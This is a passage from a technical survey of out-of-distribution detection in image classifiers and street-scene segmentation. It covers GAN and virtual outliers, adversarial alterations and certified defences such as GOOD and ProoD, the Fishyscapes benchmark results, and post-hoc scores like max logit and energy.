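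### Synthetic outliers

Lee and colleagues responded to their CIFAR-10 result differently, by generating outliers close to the familiar data. They illustrate the reason with two classes of points on a plane that extends from −50 to 50 in each direction. With 100 outliers scattered over the whole plane, the network remained overconfident in regions near the classes. When the 100 outliers were confined to the central square from −20 to 20, it was confident only around the classes themselves. A good boundary around the classes seems to make the network unsure in distant regions too. Images have thousands of dimensions, so scattering outliers over the whole space would be hopeless.

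To produce images near the boundary, Lee and colleagues adapted a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these from real training images. The generator normally learns to produce images that pass as real. Lee and colleagues added a term to its loss,

β · KL(U ‖ p(y | G(z)))

where G(z) is the generated image, U is the uniform distribution and KL measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from uniform. This term rewards the generator for images that leave the classifier unsure, while the usual GAN loss keeps them close to the familiar data. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to give uniform probabilities to the generated images.

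The share of LSUN images detected rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for the house-number classifier. These figures benefit from tuning, because Lee and colleagues chose settings using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar data set. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings, the GAN made little difference. The table gives their averages for one network design.

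| Training data | Measure | MSP | With GAN outliers | With GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) points to a likely cause. The GAN produced outliers near the familiar data but left parts of the boundary uncovered, even after much tuning on a simple example. Hendrycks and colleagues add that this kind of GAN couldn't reliably generate larger images.

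*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates outliers as features rather than images. It estimates how the features of each class are distributed, much as the Mahalanobis detector does, and samples points from the low-probability regions. It then trains the network to separate these "virtual outliers" from familiar features. Nobody has to collect outliers or check them for familiar classes, and the method also works for object detection. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports that VOS cut FPR95 on object detectors by up to 9.36% compared with the previous best method.

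The virtual outliers can reflect only the differences that the network's features capture. If a network has learned nothing that separates an unfamiliar animal from a cat, the animal's features will lie among those of the cats, and sampling outliers at the edge of the cat class will not help detect it.

### Small alterations that hide an unfamiliar object

Detectors do far worse when someone deliberately alters the unfamiliar images, even by amounts that people hardly notice. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure, the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.110 against CIFAR-100 and from 0.976 to 0.037 against SVHN. The classifier was therefore almost always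 more confident about an altered SVHN house number than about a real CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary training did slightly better, with 0.130 and 0.106, but was still far below chance.

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which replaces the original outliers with versions altered to raise the network's confidence and trains the network to be unsure about those as well. Hein and colleagues had introduced one such method, ACET, in the same paper as their theorem on ReLU networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ACET had an AUROC of 0.745 against altered CIFAR-100 images and 0.880 against altered images of house numbers.

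Results like these are hard to trust because they depend on how well the search finds harmful alterations. Meinke and colleagues tested ACET and a later method, ATOM, which selects informative outliers for adversarial training, and found both much less robust than an earlier paper had claimed. They then retrained both methods with a different network and used OpenImages as the outliers. For CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on altered house numbers, the AUROC was 0.046 with ACET, down from 0.880, and 0.241 with ATOM. The drop for ACET could come from the new network, the new outliers or a better search. Meinke and colleagues also note that training sometimes produced almost no robustness. ATOM was more robust on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.670 on altered house numbers, but the classifier's accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training.

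*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) compared a wider range of detectors and also altered the familiar images to make them look unfamiliar. The table gives AUROC values for three of the detectors. The first uses a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and the other two, HAT and ALOE, use adversarial training.

| Detector | Altered images | MNIST | Places | CIFAR-10 |
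|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Unfamiliar only | 0.192 | 0.419 | 0.485 |
| Vision transformer | Both | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.058 |
| HAT | Unfamiliar only | 0.988 | 0.524 | 0.291 |
| HAT | Both | 0.943 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| ALOE | Unfamiliar only | 0.947 | 0.439 | 0.168 |
| ALOE | Both | 0.731 | 0.141 | 0.030 |

The adversarially trained detectors withstood alterations to handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. On CIFAR-10 they did worse than the vision transformer when only the unfamiliar images were altered, so their robustness didn't extend to unfamiliar photographs that resemble familiar ones.

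Researchers disagree about whether to alter the familiar images too. Meinke and colleagues leave them unaltered, arguing that an altered familiar image may be so untypical that flagging it is reasonable, and that protecting familiar images reduces accuracy. An altered obstacle that passes as familiar could also cause an accident, whereas flagging an altered familiar scene causes a false alarm. False alarms still matter if an attacker can use them to stop a car at will, so testing with altered familiar images is relevant for some systems.

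*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) proposes a defence that applies an idea from the theory of stable systems to a network's features. Such systems stay close to their resting state after a small disturbance. Given the record of ACET and ATOM, the robustness figures for any such defence need independent tests that search for altered inputs with methods designed for that defence.

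### Interval bounds

A search that finds no harmful alteration doesn't prove that none exists. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore compute an upper limit on the network's confidence for every possible alteration up to a given size. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each value the network computes with a range.

Suppose two pixel values are 0.50 and 0.20, and each may change by 0.01. Their ranges are 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.19 to 0.21. If a unit in the next layer computes 2a − 3b, its largest possible value is 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45 and its smallest is 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = 0.35. In general, a layer with weights W, constants b and activation function σ turns lower and upper limits l and u into

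u′ = σ(W₊u + W₋l + b)

l′ = σ(W₊l + W₋u + b)

where W₊ keeps only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. Repeating this through the network gives an upper limit u_kl on the gap between the logits of any two classes k and l, and the confidence can't exceed

max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl)

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 23%. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence in any class is guaranteed to stay below 22.7% for every permitted alteration of a photograph of a chimpanzee.

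The limits are safe but can be far too wide. Two units may depend on the same pixel, and the calculation can treat that pixel as bright for one unit and dark for the other. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the method needs fairly shallow networks and special training. GOOD trains with outliers, as Outlier Exposure does, but lowers the upper limit for the whole neighbourhood of each outlier.

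Even after filtering, 80 Million Tiny Images contains some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. If training enforces guaranteed low confidence on a picture of a dog among the outliers, the network also becomes less confident about familiar dogs. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained versions that apply the guarantee only to the easiest outliers in each batch and use an ordinary low-confidence loss for the rest. The table compares the methods for a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images. The certified AUROC is a lower bound on the AUROC under any permitted alteration of the unfamiliar images.

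| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered | Certified AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The true worst case for each method lies between the values in the last two columns. Training with guarantees for all outliers makes those values nearly equal, but detection on unaltered images is worse than with ordinary training.

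GOOD does much better where familiar and unfamiliar images differ more. For a house-number classifier whose inputs could be altered by up to 0.03, the certified AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.981, and accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. A version trained on MNIST had an average confidence of 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on handwritten letters, although its training included no letters. With Outlier Exposure, average confidence on the letters was 87.9%. But when inputs could be altered by up to 0.3, the limit for MNIST, GOOD's certified AUROC on letters was 0.033.

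The certificates barely reduce accuracy in the table by Bitterwolf and colleagues, as they claim, but every network in it uses a design simple enough for interval bounds. In later experiments by Meinke and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### ProoD

Meinke and colleagues removed this restriction by splitting the work between two networks. In their detector, ProoD, a small discriminator estimates the probability p(i | x) that an image is familiar, and an ordinary classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities p(y | x, i) on the assumption that it is. The combined prediction is

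p(y | x) = p(y | x, i) · p(i | x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(i | x))

If p(i | x), the discriminator's probability that the image is familiar, is 0, every class gets 1/K. The classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, so an upper bound on p(i | x) also bounds the confidence of the combined prediction. With ten classes, if p(i | x) stays at or below 0.3 for every permitted alteration, the confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, regardless of the classifier's output. Only the discriminator, which has five layers plus pooling, needs interval bounds. Meinke and colleagues train it first, then train the classifier with Outlier Exposure on the combined prediction.

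The classifier handles ordinary unfamiliar images, and the discriminator handles those altered in ways that fool the classifier. A constraint on the discriminator's last layer makes confidence fall towards 1/K far from the training data. This prevents the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues had proved for ordinary networks.

The table compares ProoD with Outlier Exposure for changes of up to 0.01. Restricted ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal.

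| Training data, unfamiliar images | Accuracy, Outlier Exposure | Accuracy, ProoD | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, ProoD | Certified AUROC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 77.3% | 77.2% | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 77.2% | 0.774 | 0.766 | 0.173 |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 97.1% | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
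| Restricted ImageNet, cars | 97.1% | 97.3% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.657 |

As Meinke and colleagues claim, ProoD loses almost no accuracy or detection performance on unaltered images, but its guarantees are modest. A score that didn't depend on the image would have an AUROC of 0.5 under any alteration, and the CIFAR-100 guarantees are well below that. The search for harmful alterations lowered ProoD's AUROC to within 0.014 of the certified value on every unfamiliar set, so the guarantees are close to its actual worst-case performance.

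The guarantees on Restricted ImageNet may be better partly because of the choice of outliers. Meinke and colleagues used the rest of ImageNet as training outliers, including several classes of cars, so the model had already trained on objects similar to the cars in the test.

A deployed detector also needs a threshold, but Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including ProoD, can give a useful guarantee for FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that threshold, none of the methods could rule out that nearly every unfamiliar image has some small alteration that gets it accepted.

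Smoothing is another way to obtain guarantees, and it doesn't depend on the network's design. It usually means averaging a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. Meinke and colleagues mention an early application to OOD detection, but its models performed much worse than the best detectors even on unaltered images. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) attempts to build a robust detector using smoothing.

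## The Fishyscapes benchmark and its forerunners, 2016–2021

Until 2019, researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on small images, with one score per image. Street scenes are harder because a detector has to score every pixel, and most of the picture is ordinary even when it contains an unfamiliar object, such as a dog. Fishyscapes, which Blum and colleagues put online in August 2019, compares detectors on this task. Its early results raised doubts about whether some of the best detectors were responding to unfamiliar objects at all.

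### Earlier test data for streets

In 2016, Pinggera and colleagues released Lost and Found, a set of photographs of small hazards on the road, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The annotators marked only the hazards and a rough outline of the road, so a test on these labels can't count false alarms on buildings or trees. Blum and colleagues considered this test too easy, because objects on a road differ clearly in texture from the road surface.

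WildDash (2018) collects driving scenes from many parts of the world and adds "negative" images unrelated to driving, such as indoor scenes. For ordinary scenes, WildDash counts "void" as a wrong answer on any labelled pixel, so a network can't improve its score by marking difficult areas as void. The negative images are unfamiliar as a whole, so they are a poor test of whether a detector can find one strange object in a normal street.

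StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, which are often useful comparisons for Fishyscapes, followed it later in 2019. Together they form the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation Benchmark (CAOS), by Hendrycks, Basart and others. StreetHazards contains simulated streets and has its own training set, while BDD-Anomaly uses driving photographs from BDD100K. The code repository, anomaly seg, includes an evaluation script and the BDD-Anomaly labels, so researchers can score their own detectors. Blum and colleagues note that the CAOS results confirm their finding that most established detectors work poorly on segmentation. They object that CAOS doesn't test detectors on objects their developers couldn't have anticipated.

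### Keeping the anomalies secret

Nobody can annotate a pixel with the correct amount of uncertainty, so Blum and colleagues test uncertainty scores indirectly, by checking whether they are higher on anomalous objects. If the test is public, developers can train a network to separate the familiar images from those particular anomalies, and a good benchmark result then doesn't show that the network would detect other anomalies. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained to reject house numbers, described in the previous section, had this problem.

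Developers submit a program to Fishyscapes, and the organisers run it on hidden images. They receive only a small validation set with the anomalies marked, which they may use to choose settings but not to train a model. Developers must also declare whether they trained on unfamiliar objects, and the organisers check this against the published description of the method.

The benchmark has three test sets. For Fishyscapes Static, the organisers cut objects out of Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes validation images. They use twelve classes that Cityscapes lacks:

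- aeroplane, boat, bottle, chair, sofa and television monitor
- bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep

The size and position of each object are random, except that no object covers the car carrying the camera. Mammals appear more often in the lower half of the picture, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. Because placement is otherwise random, a detector gains little by learning where anomalies tend to be. The 30 validation images contain different objects from the 1,000 hidden test images.

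Some Static images also have synthetic fog. The Cityscapes originals are public, so someone could cheat by storing them and subtracting the matching original from each test image to reveal the pasted object. Fog prevents this by changing the background. However, the organisers add it only to the in-distribution pixels, so a pasted dog stays clear in a hazy street. A detector could use this as another way to find the dog without recognising anything about it.

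Fishyscapes Web uses the same approach with objects from the internet. A script uses a changing list of keywords to find recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, and a person removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. The organisers planned a new version every three months. By October 2020 there were five, from March, June and September 2019 and January and October 2020. Because the organisers keep the submitted programs, they can test an old detector on pictures uploaded after its developers finished it.

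Photographing and annotating new streets several times a year would have cost too much. The organisers also considered rendering scenes in 3D, which gives consistent lighting and plausible positions, but pictures of unusual objects are much easier to find than detailed 3D models. They chose to paste pictures of objects into street photographs and adjust them to blend in. For the first Web set, they smoothed the edges of each object, matched its brightness to the pixels it covered and added colour noise. From June 2019, they also matched the objects' colours to those of the street, blurred objects according to their distance and the car's motion, and imitated the glow of overexposed areas.

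Fishyscapes Lost and Found provides the real photographs. The organisers relabelled every pixel as object, familiar background or void, so false alarms on buildings count as errors. They removed images without any hazard and sequences in which the hazards were children or bicycles, since Cityscapes includes both. This left 100 validation images and 275 test images from different places. The streets also differ from those in Cityscapes, with many small residential roads, industrial areas and car parks. The objects are usually very small.

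The organisers rank methods by AP because anomalous pixels are rare, making up about 2.5% of the evaluated pixels in Static and 0.3% in Lost and Found. They also report FPR95, here the share of normal pixels flagged, and the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the network segments ordinary Cityscapes images. To compute mIoU, they divide the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assigned to a class by the number that either assigned to it, then average over the classes.

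### Adapting the detectors to pixels

Blum and colleagues applied all the detectors to DeepLabv3+, then one of the best segmentation networks. The softmax baselines needed almost no adaptation, since they compute the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the entropy at each pixel. ODIN's temperature scaling barely improved on MSP in early experiments, and the team could not use its input perturbation because the network and images were too large for GPU memory.

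Two detectors train on the void regions of Cityscapes as out-of-distribution examples. One learns to give those pixels a high softmax entropy, much as Outlier Exposure does. The other, the void classifier, adds "void" as an extra class and uses its output as the score. The organisers avoided Pascal VOC as training data because it supplies the test objects, but void regions can include similar objects. Cityscapes annotators labelled bags, rubbish bins, wheelchairs and animals as void, among other things, and half of the Static classes are animals.

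Bayesian DeepLab adds dropout layers to the middle of the network and passes each image through it several times. Its score is the mutual information, which is high where the runs disagree.

#### The Dirichlet prior network

An ensemble or a dropout network needs several predictions to distinguish an ambiguous pixel from an unfamiliar one. Malinin and Gales proposed a network in 2018 that tries to do this with a single prediction. It uses the logits z to define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible list of class probabilities. The distribution has one parameter per class:

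α_c = exp(z_c)

The average of this distribution is α_c / Σ_k α_k, which is the ordinary softmax probability. The larger the sum of the parameters, the more tightly the distribution is concentrated around that average. With three classes, if every α is 1, all lists of probabilities are equally likely. If every α is 100, nearly all the density lies close to one third for each class. Softmax gives one third per class in both cases, but the second distribution indicates high confidence that the pixel is evenly ambiguous, while the first indicates no knowledge of the probabilities, which is what the network should output for an unfamiliar object.

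Training encourages this with a loss that has three parts:

L = E_in[KL(Dir(α_in) ‖ Dir(α(x)))] + E_out[KL(Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α(x′)))] + classification loss

For a familiar pixel x, the target α_in is about 99 for the correct class and small for the others, so the Dirichlet distribution is sharp. For an unfamiliar pixel x′, the target is flat. Blum and colleagues again used void pixels as the unfamiliar examples. The score is the distribution's differential entropy, and a high value indicates an unfamiliar pixel.

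The loss was hard to use on a network this large. Training converged only with the weight of the first two terms reduced to a tenth and all but the last layer initialized from a trained DeepLab. A variant with a different first term never converged.

#### Neighbours and flows in feature space

The remaining detectors leave the segmentation network as it is and compare its features at a given location with those from the training images. The nearest-neighbour detector finds the 20 most similar training features and estimates a density from their similarity, with a low density indicating that the location is unfamiliar. One layer of DeepLab produces more than 10,000 feature vectors per image, and each vector needs its own search, so Blum and colleagues used a single layer and stored features from only 1,000 of the 2,975 training images.

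Another version checks whether the neighbours belong to the class that the network predicts. This works for image classifiers, where each training image has one label. In a segmentation network, a feature vector covers a patch that may contain several classes, such as road, kerb and a parked car, so the organisers had to link the vector to all of them.

Their own detector replaces the search with a normalizing flow, the kind of density model that had failed on whole images. The flow learns the density of the features z instead of the pixels. Features should follow a simpler distribution than photographs of streets, and the flow summarises all the training features in its weights, so the detector doesn't need to store them. For a layer with one vector per block of 16 × 16 pixels, the training set provided about 22 million vectors.

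Different layers have vectors of different lengths, and their densities are on very different scales. To make them comparable, the detector subtracts the average over the training features of the same layer:

N̄(z) = −log p(z) − average of −log p over the training features

A high N̄ indicates an unfamiliar pixel. The detector can combine the values from different layers using a weighted average, with weights learned by logistic regression on the Lost and Found validation images, or it can take their minimum. If a pixel has values of 40, 35 and 2 at three layers, the minimum is 2 and the pixel counts as familiar. Taking the minimum is meant to avoid flagging familiar things that look improbable at some layers because they are rare in the training data.

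### The 2019 results

The table gives the results from Blum and colleagues in percent. L&F stands for Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

| Detector | L&F, AP | L&F, FPR95 | Static, AP | Static, FPR95 | Web March 2019, AP | Web June 2019, AP | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.3 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 80.3 |
| MSP | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 39.8 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 80.3 |
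| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 80.3 |
| High entropy on void | 1.7 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 23.6 | 33.8 | 43.9 | 79.0 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 15.5 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 84.6 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 70.5 |
| Neighbours, density | 3.5 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 80.3 |
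| Neighbours, by class | 0.8 | – | 15.8 | – | 20.4 | 16.1 | 80.3 |
| Flow, one layer | 3.0 | 32.9 | 40.9 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 30.4 | 80.3 |
| Flow, weighted layers | 4.7 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 13.4 | 73.2 | 40.4 | 80.3 |
| Flow, minimum | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 80.3 |

The class-based neighbour detector has no FPR95 because it never caught 95% of the anomalous pixels at any usable threshold.

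None of these detectors would be safe to rely on in a car. The void classifier had the lowest FPR95 on Lost and Found, at 22.1%. Because only 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, about 99 in every 100 pixels it flags at that rate are false alarms. The Dirichlet network had by far the highest AP there, so the pixels it ranked as most suspicious were often real hazards. But its FPR95 was slightly worse than MSP's because it ranked some hazards very low.

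The void classifier clearly beat the version trained to give high-entropy predictions on void pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite for image classifiers. The results may differ because the void pixels resemble the test objects unusually closely, which suits a reject class.

However, the extra class made the model much worse at recognising ordinary classes such as roads and pedestrians, which would be a serious drawback in a car. It lowered mIoU on Cityscapes by 9.9 points, from 80.3% to 70.4%, while training for high entropy lowered it by only 1.3. The Dirichlet network lost 9.8 points. Bayesian DeepLab lost 6.5, but it also used a different version of the underlying network (Xception-65 instead of Xception-71), so dropout may not account for all of the loss.

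Softmax confidence did better when the task was to find the network's ordinary mistakes. Blum and colleagues tested this on a mixture of foggy scenes and photographs from WildDash and Mapillary Vistas, another varied collection of street scenes. MSP had an AP of 67.4%, against 38.9% for random scores. Bayesian DeepLab reached 73.8% with the entropy of its averaged predictions, but that comparison is unfair to MSP because the Bayesian network segmented these images much worse, with an mIoU of 30.3% compared with 45.5%. It presumably made more mistakes, which raises AP even if the score is no better at detecting them.

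### What were the detectors responding to?

In March 2019, the flow with the minimum rule appeared to be the best method, with an AP of 78.9% on the Web set. In June, after the organisers had improved the blending, its AP fell to 41.9% and its FPR95 rose from 9.3% to 47.1%.

The AP of all five scores based on neighbours or flows fell between March and June, while that of every other detector stayed about the same or rose. This suggests that the feature-based detectors had been reacting to traces of the pasting. An object that is sharper than its surroundings, or has different colours, can produce unusual features even if it belongs to a familiar class. The objects had changed as well as the blending, but harder objects are unlikely to explain the drop, because they would probably have lowered the other detectors' AP too.

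From January 2020, Blum and colleagues tested this by also pasting familiar objects (cars, people, trucks, buses, trains and bicycles from the Cityscapes training set) into the Web images. A detector that reacts to pasting should flag these objects too, which should lower its AP. The added objects had no visible effect on the feature-based detectors, and the organisers concluded that the June blending had fixed the problem.

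The control is incomplete because the organisers placed the anomalies at random and adapted their colours to the new street, but did neither for the familiar objects. A detector could therefore flag the anomalies and not the familiar objects by reacting to the recolouring, or to an object floating in front of a building. The test mainly rules out that a detector is reacting to the steps applied to both kinds of object.

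The detectors' ranking changed on real photographs, which gave another reason for doubt. By AP, the minimum-rule flow fell from first on Static to fifth on Lost and Found, while the Dirichlet network rose from seventh to first. Rare anomalies lower AP for every detector, so they don't readily explain such a large change in the order.

Lost and Found has no pasted objects, but its streets look different from those in Cityscapes. In such scenes, Blum and colleagues saw many false alarms from the void classifier in places where DeepLab also predicted the wrong class. The detector may have been flagging an unfamiliar car park, which is covariate shift, instead of the box standing on it, which is the semantic shift the benchmark is meant to test. Based on example images, the 2019 paper credits the Dirichlet network with telling the two apart.

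When Blum and colleagues plotted the features of individual images, the anomalous pixels formed a separate group in a case where the flow succeeded. In a case where it failed, they lay close to familiar pixels and had similar densities. The plots don't show which of at least two possible causes explains the flow's failures. The segmentation network may have given anomalous and familiar pixels nearly the same features, in which case no density model could separate them. Or the flow may not have been accurate enough to give low density to the gaps between familiar features.

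### Revised conclusions in 2021

The 2019 paper concluded that, on most of the data sets, training on a fixed set of unfamiliar examples worked about as well as training without them. In the 2021 journal version, however, Blum and colleagues report that on every data set the best detector had trained on unfamiliar data and beat the best one trained without it by at least 38%. The change came from new submissions, especially SynBoost and the outlier head of Bevandić and colleagues. An outlier head is an extra output of the segmentation network that learns from familiar and unfamiliar images to give each pixel an anomaly score.

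The table shows results for some of the detectors, in percent. The October 2020 figures come from Wizwand's *Anomaly Segmentation on Fishyscapes Web Oct. 2020 v1 (test)*, a listing of published results. The Lost and Found figures for the outlier head and SynBoost come from Wizwand's *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection on Fishyscapes FS LAF*, and the rest are from 2019. Bevandić and colleagues submitted three variants of their detector, so the two outlier-head results may come from different variants.

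| Detector | L&F, AP | L&F, FPR95 | Web October 2020, AP | Web October 2020, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 43.2 | 15.8 | 61.3 | 18.9 |
| Outlier head | 31.3 | 19.0 | 64.0 | 18.8 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 47.4 | 30.0 | 76.6 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 9.8 | 38.5 | 35.8 | 25.7 |
| Flow on features | 4.3 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 16.6 | 39.8 |

The results on the Web set matter most for the revised conclusion, because the developers of SynBoost and the outlier head couldn't have known which pictures the script would find. Both detectors still did well. They also did comparatively well on real photographs, so traces of pasting can't fully explain their scores.

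The journal version is less favourable to the Dirichlet network, whose results varied so much from one Web set to the next that Blum and colleagues suspected it of overfitting to particular types of object in the void regions. The flow's remaining advantage is that it leaves the segmentation unchanged, and with a single layer it is nearly as fast as the simple detectors. Detectors that do more processing after the segmentation took up to a hundred times as long. Small differences in speed mean little, since inefficient code alone made softmax entropy over 0.2 seconds slower than MSP.

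The lead of detectors trained on unfamiliar data soon shrank on Lost and Found. Wizwand lists results from a December 2021 paper in which a newer detector, NFlowJS, reached an AP of 39.4% without auxiliary data. Its AP was slightly below SynBoost's, but its FPR95 of 9.0% was better. SML, also listed as using no auxiliary data, had an AP of 31.7%. The listing uses this label loosely, since it also applies it to the void classifier, which trains on void pixels as outliers.

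Even an accurate map of anomalous pixels doesn't separate adjacent objects. Two sheep standing together can form a single region, but a car may need to track them separately. *OoDIS* (2024) extended the most common anomaly segmentation benchmarks, including Fishyscapes Lost and Found, to detecting individual objects, and found that existing methods had not solved this task.

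## Scores added to finished classifiers, 2019–2024

Some of the detectors tested on Fishyscapes needed a retrained network, and several of those networks became much worse at segmenting ordinary streets. A post-hoc detector avoids this because it computes its score on a finished network without changing the weights. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance already worked this way. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers proposed many more such scores for image classifiers and increasingly tested them on ImageNet instead of CIFAR.

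### From ten classes to a thousand

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained one network design on subsets of ImageNet to measure how the number of known classes affects MSP. FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. Throughout this section, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, attribute MSP's errors to the similarity between classes. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so a classifier may clearly detect a dog but not identify its breed. If two breeds each get a logit of 10 and every other class gets a very low one, MSP is only 0.5. An unfamiliar image with logits of 4, 0 and −1 for its top three classes can get 0.976.

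Huang and Li also put together four sets of unfamiliar images for testing ImageNet classifiers. They took 10,000 plant photographs from iNaturalist, 10,000 scenes each from SUN and Places, and all 5,640 images in Textures. They chose the classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet, but later audits found objects from ImageNet classes in some of the sets.

Their own detector, MOS, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals and plants, and adds an "others" class to each. An unfamiliar image should get a high "others" probability in every group, so MOS uses the lowest of these probabilities as its score, and a higher score means the image is more likely to be unfamiliar. MOS reduced the average FPR95 from 77.0% to 40.0%, but it requires retraining at least the last layer.

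More elaborate training is often impractical on datasets as large as ImageNet. For *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) could not run VOS, which generates outlier features, on ImageNet with their hardware. A post-hoc score avoids this problem because it works on a network that someone else has already trained.

### Max logit and energy

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the largest logit before softmax:

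MaxLogit(x) = max_k z_k(x)

A low value means the image is probably unfamiliar. The dog photograph above scores 10 and the unfamiliar image 4, so they are now ranked correctly. For a classifier trained on Places365, max logit raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858. Much of the gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of new kinds of scene, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the average improved by only 0.001, so tests on small data sets would have shown almost no difference.

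Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits instead:

−E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

E is the energy, and a high energy means "unfamiliar". The two scores are closely related to MSP, because

log MSP(x) = max_k z_k(x) − log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

The logarithm of MSP is the largest logit minus the negative energy. Both tend to be higher for familiar images, and the subtraction removes their common level. For example, images with logits (10, 6, 5) and (4, 0, −1) both have an MSP of 0.976, but their negative energies are 10.02 and 4.02.

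A logit is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. A high top logit usually indicates strong evidence for its class, while a high MSP indicates only that the evidence for that class is stronger than for the others. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

On CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average and fell on two of the sets, from 0.885 to 0.852 on Textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers. FPR95 still improved on both of these sets, but it measures performance at a single threshold, while AUROC covers the whole ranking.

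The training loss of an ordinary classifier doesn't determine the energy of an image. Adding the same number to all of the image's logits changes its energy by that number but leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Liu and colleagues' description of energy as provably aligned with the density of the inputs thus seems too strong for such a classifier. They do show that training tends to lower the energy of familiar images, but they don't establish a lower limit on the energy of unfamiliar ones.

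The level can also be misleading when some classes have higher average logits than others. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's mean logit over familiar images before computing the energy. If "dog" averages 2 and "cup" averages 0, an unfamiliar image with a "dog" logit of 6 looks more familiar than a real cup with a "cup" logit of 5. After the correction, their logits are 4 and 5, so the cup looks more familiar.

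The energy score, −E(x; T) = T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T), has a temperature T, as ODIN does, but a high temperature makes detection worse. As T grows, the score approaches the average logit plus a constant, so the top logit counts no more than any other. Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1, so the temperature needs no tuning.

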